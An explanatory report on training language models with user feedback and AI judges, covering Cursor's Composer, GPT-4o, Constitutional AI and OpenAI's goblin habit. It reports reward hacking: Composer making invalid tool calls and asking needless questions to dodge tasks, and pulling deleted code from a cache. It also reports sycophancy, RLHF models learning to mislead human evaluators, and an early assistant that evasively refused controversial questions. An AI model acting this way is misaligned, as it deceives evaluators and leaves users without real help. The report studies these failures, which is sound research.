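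These results make OpenAI's explanation more believable, because adding a reward for users' approval lowered helpfulness even though the reward for helpfulness kept its old weight. They don't show that the same thing happened to GPT-4o, which was a different model with a different feedback button. The gain in hearts is also small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000.

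### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Tab was the first model Cursor trained on live user behaviour. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor sees many acceptances and rejections.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

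0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, and nearly all of the improvement came from interrupting them less.

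The training uses a policy gradient, a method that changes the weights in proportion to the average of:

R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the model's action, R is the reward and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The calculation is correct only for actions that the current model has taken, so after each update Cursor must release the new version and collect fresh reactions. This took one and a half to two hours for Tab.

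In 2026 Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that these simulations can reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer's behaviour, and that training on live use avoids the need to simulate a person.

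Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current Composer. Users' reactions are a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch of them. Software turns the reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

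Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B tests with Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no baselines or margins of error. The largest is in speed, which does not measure the quality of the code.

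### Two ways to avoid a low reward

Composer also learned two tricks. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples never earned a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The policy gradient explains how this can happen without any plan to cheat. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1 and the model succeeds at a type of task 20 per cent of the time. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6. Examples with broken calls were discarded, so they had no effect on the weights, which amounts to a reward of 0. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely without penalising broken calls, and the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as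 negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, even a genuine attempt that will probably fail has a higher expected reward.

Composer's other trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited anything. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling sharply. It changed the reward to stabilise that share, but has not published the new formula.

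Both tricks let Composer avoid a task without penalty, much as Tab received a reward of 0 for showing nothing. This was deliberate and sensible for Tab, since a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But if Composer avoids a request to fix a bug, the programmer still has the bug.

Ordinary tests can miss a habit like this. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of "eager editing", which checks that the model leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question. A model that hardly ever edits would do well on it. Another evaluation, of how the model handles ambiguous requests, comes closer to testing for the habit. Cursor also watches for new habits during simulated training, where it found that Composer had begun writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and had stopped using every tool except the terminal. It says it adds rewards for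 good behaviour when such habits appear.

### Are real users harder to cheat than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere between data collection and the final reward. But they argue that it is also harder to do undetected. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model.

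That last step is correct, but the GPT-4o case shows how much depends on the "if". A thumbs rating recorded whether an answer had pleased the user, and flattery did please users. Those in the A/B test preferred HH and came back to it more often, so the ratings and usage figures from before the launch favoured releasing it. Users did expose the fault within days of the full release, which supports Cursor's argument, but by then everyone had the faulty model.

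Composer's habit of asking questions also fits the argument poorly. Users may well have found the questions annoying, but the reward never penalised them, and Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code. Real users can correct a model only if their annoyance affects the reward or reaches someone who can change it.

Programmers do have a better way to judge an answer than most people who ask a chatbot for advice, because a crash shows that code has failed, however politely the model presents it. But they are less likely to notice problems that build up slowly. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared warnings from an automatic code checker before and after open-source projects adopted Cursor. New warnings about complex code rose from about 8 to 23 per project per month, and warnings about naming, leftover code and style rose similarly. The study covers Cursor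 in general, not Composer's live training, and does not establish what caused the increases. Still, it shows why an edit that persists is not necessarily good, since programmers may keep messy code for months and a reward for persistence would count it as a success.

Cheating in a simulation can also be detected. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes some tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that engineers had deleted from a codebase with an agent's help. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both hacks with AI monitoring tools. The hacks did no harm to customers, whereas a hack in live training affects real work until somebody fixes it.

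Cursor's argument therefore holds best for faults that users notice quickly and dislike, such as a failed tool call. It holds less well for flattery, which users don't dislike, and for messy code, which they often don't notice quickly.

### Ratings and observed behaviour

Both kinds of user signal are biased. Ratings come from the few people who choose to give them. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, warns that people who use AI for some tasks may be more critical than people who use it for others, so ratings can mislead about which tasks AI does well. The study also used an AI model to judge whether each conversation had completed the user's task.

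Observed behaviour covers nearly everyone, including people who never rate an answer, but its meaning is less clear than a rating's. Somebody may keep an edit because it is good or because they haven't read it, and may continue a conversation because they enjoy it or because they still lack an answer. Tracking behaviour would not have prevented OpenAI's mistake, because HH's users both preferred its answers and returned more often, so a reward for daily use would probably have favoured the same model.

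Meta's experience with its social chatbots suggests that it matters more whether a model is tested with a different signal from the one used to train it. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried five user signals, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user replied within ten minutes, and found them noisy even after heavy filtering. Only predictions of a reply and of a thumbs-up were reliable, and they used these to select examples for the model to imitate. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from trained annotators' preferences.

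Their twelfth version overfitted that reward. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. On conversations from internal testers, it did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. An A/B test then showed that engagement among active users had fallen by 2.9 per cent. The test revealed the problem because it measured users' behaviour, while the reward had come mainly from annotators. Nie and colleagues now treat a gap between the two reward-model figures as a warning and try to keep both below 65 per cent. Engagement is also a biased measure, though, and HH could still have passed a test of this kind.

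Signals also differ in how quickly they arrive. A user can click a thumb within seconds of reading an answer. Composer gets a reaction to most edits within an hour, which makes a five-hour cycle possible. But a company that releases a version every five hours could release more than 30 before a fault that takes a week to show appeared in the data. Slower signals can capture more of the consequences. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

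Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI said it would weight more heavily, takes even longer to measure. Han and colleagues looked at which users were still active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. A 10-point rise in the share of first-day messages with a heart went with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same rise for thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and for thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. These are correlations, and the researchers warn that retention is much harder to predict from a single answer. Retention also doesn't measure whether the chatbot helped the people who came back.

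A thumbs-down identifies a bad answer but not what was wrong with it. Han and colleagues found their chatbot's changes hard to interpret because users, not researchers, had defined the reward. They had to read samples and measure tone to work out what the chatbot had learned from users' heart reactions. Behaviour can be more specific than a rating. If a programmer deletes three lines of an edit and keeps the rest, engineers know where to look for the problem. Similarly, a sudden fall in editing points to a particular part of the reward.

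The user's next message is often the most informative reaction, since it may explain what went wrong, but software has trouble interpreting these messages reliably. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' messages in English conversations, using labels the users had supplied themselves. On their measure, a perfect detector scores 100 per cent and random guessing scores 17.8, the share of messages with a dissatisfaction label. Their models beat guessing by at most 15 points. A programmer's complaint that the tests still fail is probably easier to detect, but Cursor's figure for dissatisfied follow-ups depends on how well its software detects dissatisfaction.

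Training a model on the content of users' complaints does not guarantee improvement either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on what users' follow-up messages said and on whether they were positive or negative. This improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### Hints at the point of error

Even an accurate judgement of a finished task gives little guidance on how to improve it. Composer's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In Composer 2's simulated training, the final reward applied to every token the model wrote. Suppose the model makes 300 tool calls, one of them to a tool that does not exist. It gets the error "Tool not found", carries on and completes the task. The reward is high, so training reinforces the mistaken call along with the 299 good ones.

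For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a correction at the point of the mistake. If the model calls an unavailable tool, for example, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, into the text the model sees just before the call. The hint lowers the probability the model gives to the unavailable tool and raises the probability of a valid one. The probabilities with the hint serve as the "teacher", and the same model without the hint is the "student". Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two for that turn only.

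For example, if the student gives the missing tool a probability of 70 per cent and the teacher gives it 1 per cent, training pushes the student's figure down towards 1 per cent. The model gradually learns to act as if it had seen the reminder. The hints add to the usual reward, which is given at the end for the whole task.

This method combines features of imitation and reward. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't require anyone to write out the correct response, and its signal is far more precise than a single score. But the teacher is the same model with a hint added, so the method works best for things the model can already do when prompted. A person or an automated system also has to find the mistake and choose the right hint. Cursor used the method for a range of behaviours, from coding style to how the model communicates, but its announcement does not compare results with and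 without the hints.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a closely related method that takes the hint from the user. In its example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers that YES, water is wet, and the user complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. The training signal for each token of the original answer is:

log P(token | request and complaint) − log P(token | request)

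"YES" is still a good start once the model has seen the complaint, so its signal is close to zero or positive. The extra words become less likely, so they get a negative signal. If the probability of the token after "YES" falls from 50 to 5 per cent, for example, its signal is about −2.3. The user has shown which part of the answer was wrong without clicking anything, as long as the model recognises the message as a correction.

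The method also shares a weakness with thumbs ratings. When a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, that complaint also serves as a hint. If the model tends to give in under pressure, seeing the complaint makes it less likely to give the correct answer, and training could teach it to agree with the user from the start.

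## Human and AI judges compared

Paid labellers are expensive and users rate few of the answers they read, so developers soon gave part of the judging to other language models. An AI judge's prompt contains instructions, the user's request and two answers marked 1 and 2. Software can read the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, so the judge doesn't need to write out a verdict. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the label is 75 per cent for the first answer. AI judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the software swaps the order, asks again and averages the results. If the same answer gets 55 per cent in second place, its final label is 65 per cent. A reward model then learns from these labels as it would from a labeller's choices.

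### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI feedback to fix a problem that human feedback had caused. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why.

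Sixteen written principles replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels. In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. Prompted with a randomly drawn principle, the model then criticised its answer and rewrote it. In the wifi example, the new answer advised against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model produced four revisions for each prompt, and a pretrained model learned to imitate them, along with ordinary helpful answers. Some critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

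In the second phase, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chose between them using a randomly drawn principle. One principle favoured the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The AI judge replaced human labellers only for harmlessness, where it produced 182,831 comparisons. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, or 43 per cent of the total.

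Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human feedback. But these crowdworkers were newly instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human-feedback model had learned from older labels collected without that instruction. Part of the AI judge's advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which could have improved the human labels too.

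Too much training on AI feedback made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers seemed to help. Developers can change the criterion much more easily with an AI judge, because they can edit a few sentences and rerun the software, while human labellers need a new briefing and have to make new comparisons.

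### The direct comparison of 2023

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI judges on Reddit post summaries, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had the large version of Google's PaLM 2 model label them too. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small assistant. Human evaluators then judged the assistants' answers.

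| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful conversation. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

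The AI judge agreed with the human labels on summaries 78 per cent of the time, while the human labellers agreed with one another 73 to 77 per cent of the time. The judge's slightly higher figure may reflect the choice of summaries, since the researchers had kept only those on which labellers were highly confident, and these were presumably easier to judge. The judge's best agreement was 69 per cent on helpful conversation and 72 per cent on harmless conversation.

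A weaker judge was still useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human labels on summaries only 63 per cent of the time, but evaluators preferred the assistant trained on its labels to the starting model in 68 per cent of cases. The preference rate rose to 74 per cent when the same judge scored each answer directly from 1 to 10, with no separate reward model. However, Lee and colleagues warned that training could pass on and amplify a judge's biases. They recommended treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

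### What the money buys

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at $1 to more than $10, and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues tested what the same budget buys from each source. They assumed $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for an AI one, including the cost of generating the conversation. They then trained three small open models on $100 to $1,000 worth of data from each source.

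Most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. The same budgets bought only 76 to 769 human comparisons, which usually made little difference. Human data overtook the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and it never caught up on summaries. Small amounts of human data harmed one model, whose win rate on summaries fell from 41 per cent before training to 20 per cent after $300 worth and took nearly $8,000 worth to recover.

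These results don't show that the AI judge's labels were better, because the two sources contained different prompts and answers. Each model also first learned to imitate the preferred answers, so part of the gain may come from the AI-written answers. An AI judge also scored the finished models, although in a small check it agreed with two researchers about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other.

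### How often AI and human judges agree

Two judges will agree some of the time by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well as the raw percentage:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

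Human and AI judges agree often when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, judges decided whether a response broke one specific rule. The AI judge agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time (κ = 0.71), almost as often as people agreed with each other (88.9 per cent, κ = 0.76).

Overall preferences are harder for AI judges to match. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges' preferences with the majority view of three experts. GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the experts in 75.3 per cent of cases (κ = 0.44). Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed in 73.9 per cent, but its κ was only 0.27 because about 64 per cent agreement would be expected by chance.

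An automated judge can also agree with humans much less often on one category of response than its overall agreement rate suggests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated judge and a human rater sorted 105 responses by how the model had handled the request, and agreed on 68.6 per cent. The judge agreed with the rater on 35 of the 38 responses that the rater called compliance and 18 of the 21 refusals, but on only five of the 27 that the rater classed as safe help. There was only one rater, so some of these disagreements may be the rater's mistakes.

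### Errors that AI judges share

Lambert describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels as low in noise and high in bias. Noise partly cancels out when several labellers vote. But if an AI judge repeats the same errors on the same pair, having it vote again does not lower its error rate. Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling judge vote 32 times on each pair. On helpfulness, 92 per cent of the votes matched the majority, which shows that the judge was consistent but not necessarily accurate.

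Using several AI models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the co-scientist study, a majority vote of three AI judges agreed with the experts 69.2 per cent of the time, less often than the best judge alone.

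An AI judge's own errors distort its scores in a predictable way. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers using their own answers as the key. Each judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong when they had got the question wrong themselves.

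*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar patterns when comparing language models with "decision models", a cheaper kind of automated judge with a different design. The judges agreed with each other more than their accuracy against human labels would suggest, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper suggests possible causes, including shared training data, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but could not separate them.

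Some biases concern presentation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on 30 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was formatted in markdown, with headings and bullet points for example, and the other was in plain prose. Four judges almost always preferred the markdown, but human readers did not share this preference. This bias is especially harmful in training because a model can easily change its formatting.

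### Why a judge can miss a correction

A judge's blind spots matter most when the model being corrected shares them. Earlier researchers had found that answers revised in response to users' complaints scored no better than answers rewritten without the complaints. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) suspected that the automated judges were at fault.

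To test this, they needed answers with known errors. They took 500 difficult requests, such as programming and maths problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made 2,000 faulty versions of these answers by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing one name or number with another, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error, as a user might, explaining how to fix it.

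The researchers also collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations, leaving out matters of taste. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash (large) and Qwen3-8B (small), revised every faulty answer once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem.

| Faulty answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
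| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

For the small model on planted errors, the paper's tables show a similar gain, from 49.2 to 80.8 per cent. Vaguer feedback, which only told the model that it was wrong, also raised the fix rate, by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

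Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. Both revisions may have fixed the problem, so preferring the one made without feedback isn't always a mistake. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. In real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 34 per cent of 215 cases for the large model and 54 per cent of 274 cases for the small one. For the large model, it chose the uncorrected answer in 63 per cent of cases and declared a tie in the rest. On planted errors, it chose the corrected answer in 55 per cent of cases for the large model and 81 per cent for the small one.

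To choose the corrected answer for the right reason, a judge has to recognise that the other answer is still wrong, which takes much the same knowledge as finding the error. A judge that doesn't notice the missing condition in the database command will treat both versions as correct and choose on other grounds, such as tone or layout. It may well choose the uncorrected answer, because a model that finds no error can still improve the style. A model's classification of the revisions showed that feedback had shifted them from style towards content.

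Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this explanation by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions of planted errors. It chose the corrected answer 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, but only 72.2 per cent when it had needed feedback. A stronger judge helped only when it was much more capable than the model it was judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about the small model's revisions 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when the small model judged its own. On the large model's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the large model itself, at about 54 per cent.

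Missing knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. Differences in style also seem to make the judge miss errors it could otherwise detect. When it compared o3's original answers with the faulty copies, which differed in little except the error, it chose the original at least 96 per cent of the time for every type of error, although those pairs included many easy errors.

The main weakness of the experiment is that a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on planted errors (κ = 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (κ = 0.24). Many of the 215 and 274 cases may therefore not belong in the comparison, and in some of them the judge may have been right to prefer the revision made without feedback. The model that checked the fixes also saw the user's complaint, so it may have credited revisions for following a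 mistaken one. These problems make the figures of 34 and 54 per cent much less reliable than those for planted errors. Human judges could not settle the question because they found the answers too long and the subjects too varied to compare reliably.

### When people accept wrong answers

Training a model can also make people worse at judging its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

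In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

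The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. There were too few human judgements of code to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers used a program that rewarded code if it passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

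| Task and reward | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people's approval of their answers rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points. In the first row, evaluators judging the trained model's answers were wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two options. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they were not making less effort. Between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on those answers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

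When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards were the cause, not reinforcement learning itself. The programming result also shows that replacing people with a program doesn't solve the problem if the program checks only what a hurried person would.

The experiment used small models, two kinds of task and short deadlines. People can do much better with more time. The correct answers to the reading questions, for example, came from groups of people working without a time limit.

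### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI judges tend to miss errors that models in general have trouble finding, and they can overrate polished answers. People tend to miss errors that take longer to find than they have, and they make more random mistakes. Sending some of the answers to people can therefore improve on an AI judge alone. The gain in accuracy is:

gain = s × (h − a)

Here, s is the share of answers that people judge, and h and a are the accuracy of people and of the AI on that share. People can be less accurate than the AI overall and still raise the combined accuracy, as long as they are more accurate on the answers they judge. Developers also need a way to identify those answers in advance.

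Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that combining human and AI judges made fact-checking more accurate than using either alone. Their AI judge searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences with 87.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of people. They ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences (14.6 per cent) where confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Giving these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

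Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when people also saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing them the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict made them rely on the AI too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so developers may need to adjust how work is divided between people and AI over time.

The same approach achieved much less on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it on general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and detecting deception. Combining people with the AI raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 per cent of items, which limited the possible gain. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was no guide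 to which items to send to people.

Mixing human and AI labels in the training data does not seem to help. Lee and colleagues found no improvement over human labels alone, and most of the mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tried did worse than the better of the two sources. A balanced mixture is also hard to achieve because AI labels are so much cheaper. At the prices in Banerjee and colleagues' study, spending 90 per cent of the budget on human labels still leaves enough to buy about 14 AI comparisons for every human one.

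Choosing which comparisons people label and leaving the rest to an AI works better than giving all of them to either. For *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected both human and GPT-4 labels for about 10,000 comparisons. They trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels and fitted a formula to predict a mixture's performance from the kinds of comparison people had labelled. The mixture with the highest predicted performance beat both all-human and all-AI labels by 7 to 13 per cent on RewardBench, a test of reward models. But the researchers had also used RewardBench to fit the formula, and the gain on other benchmarks was only 2 to 3 per cent.

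In *Hybrid preferences*, Miranda (2024) reports that a mixture of human and AI labels, about 37 per cent of them human, did better than human labels alone on the researchers' own data. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple requests may not need a person, while the most complex may be at least as hard for people as for AI.

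Developers can also use a smaller set of human labels to estimate and correct the AI judge's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that this works better than simply mixing human and AI labels.

Disagreement between AI judges is an easy way to find labels that need checking. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), which used AI judges to compare grammar corrections, unanimous verdicts matched the human consensus in 77.4 per cent of cases and split verdicts in 57.9 per cent. People also disagreed more on the split cases, so some of these may have no clear answer. The unanimous verdicts still contradicted the human consensus more than a fifth of the time, so people also need to check a random sample of the cases on which the AI judges agree.

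## A style reward that spread: the goblins in OpenAI's models

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors about unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one reward meant to teach the model an optional personality. The habit did little harm, but OpenAI published more of its reasoning than companies usually do, including how the habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

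### From complaints to a suspect

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI was not especially alarmed by this at the time.

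GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026, and Gizmodo reports that some users were seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, added a system prompt telling the model to be a mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". According to PC Gamer, goblin mentions under Nerdy had risen by 3,881 per cent, or about fortyfold, since GPT-5.2. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions.

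Nerdy's share of the mentions was therefore about 27 times its share of the responses. The contrast with ChatGPT's other responses is larger still, since they made up 97.5 per cent of the total and contained 33.3 per cent of the mentions:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

This narrowed the search but did not establish a cause. OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions, because goblins had become more common from one model to the next. A prompt that demands playfulness will produce some goblins even if nothing is wrong with the training, and people who pick a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, but neither explanation easily accounts for that increase.

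### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI's researchers used Codex to compare outputs the model had written during reinforcement learning. They set outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" against outputs for the same task that contained neither, and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

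Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks are more likely to produce answers that mention goblins, and those tasks may also earn high scores for unrelated reasons. Even a small bonus for goblins can have a large effect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1 per cent of Nerdy answers mention a goblin and that the drift penalty is β = 0.1. If mentioning a goblin adds 0.2 points to the reward, the ideal trained model mentions one in 7 per cent of answers. If it adds 0.5 points, the model does so in 60 per cent.

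OpenAI did not publish the size of the real bonus, and 76.2 per cent is only the share of datasets in which there was one. The comparison also can't separate the word from the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful overall, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Goblins would spread either way, but if playfulness earned the bonus, another whimsical word might replace them once they were removed. OpenAI's later search of its training data did find further tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the same answer again would have helped to show whether the word or the style was rewarded, but OpenAI does not report trying this.

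### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other responses. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The model uses the same weights in every setting, so training it under one prompt can change its answers under another.

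The habit could spread and still look concentrated in Nerdy if goblin mentions grew by the same proportion everywhere. If mentions under Nerdy rise from 10 to 100 per thousand responses, and the rate elsewhere stays 78 times lower, mentions elsewhere rise from about 0.13 to 1.3 per thousand. Both rates increase tenfold, but Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions stays the same. The parallel rise doesn't prove that the habit transferred from Nerdy, because a different change in training that favoured creatures everywhere would look similar. OpenAI says only that the evidence taken together "suggests" transfer.

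The second way the habit spread was through the training data. After the reward made goblins more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learned to imitate them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. At this stage the habit can spread without the reward, because the model learns to imitate every word of an example, including words that no judge particularly favoured.

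In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of this in two small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers that always included the word "Goblin", using the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and then tested it under other prompts. They also tried penalising changes to how the model answers without a system prompt.

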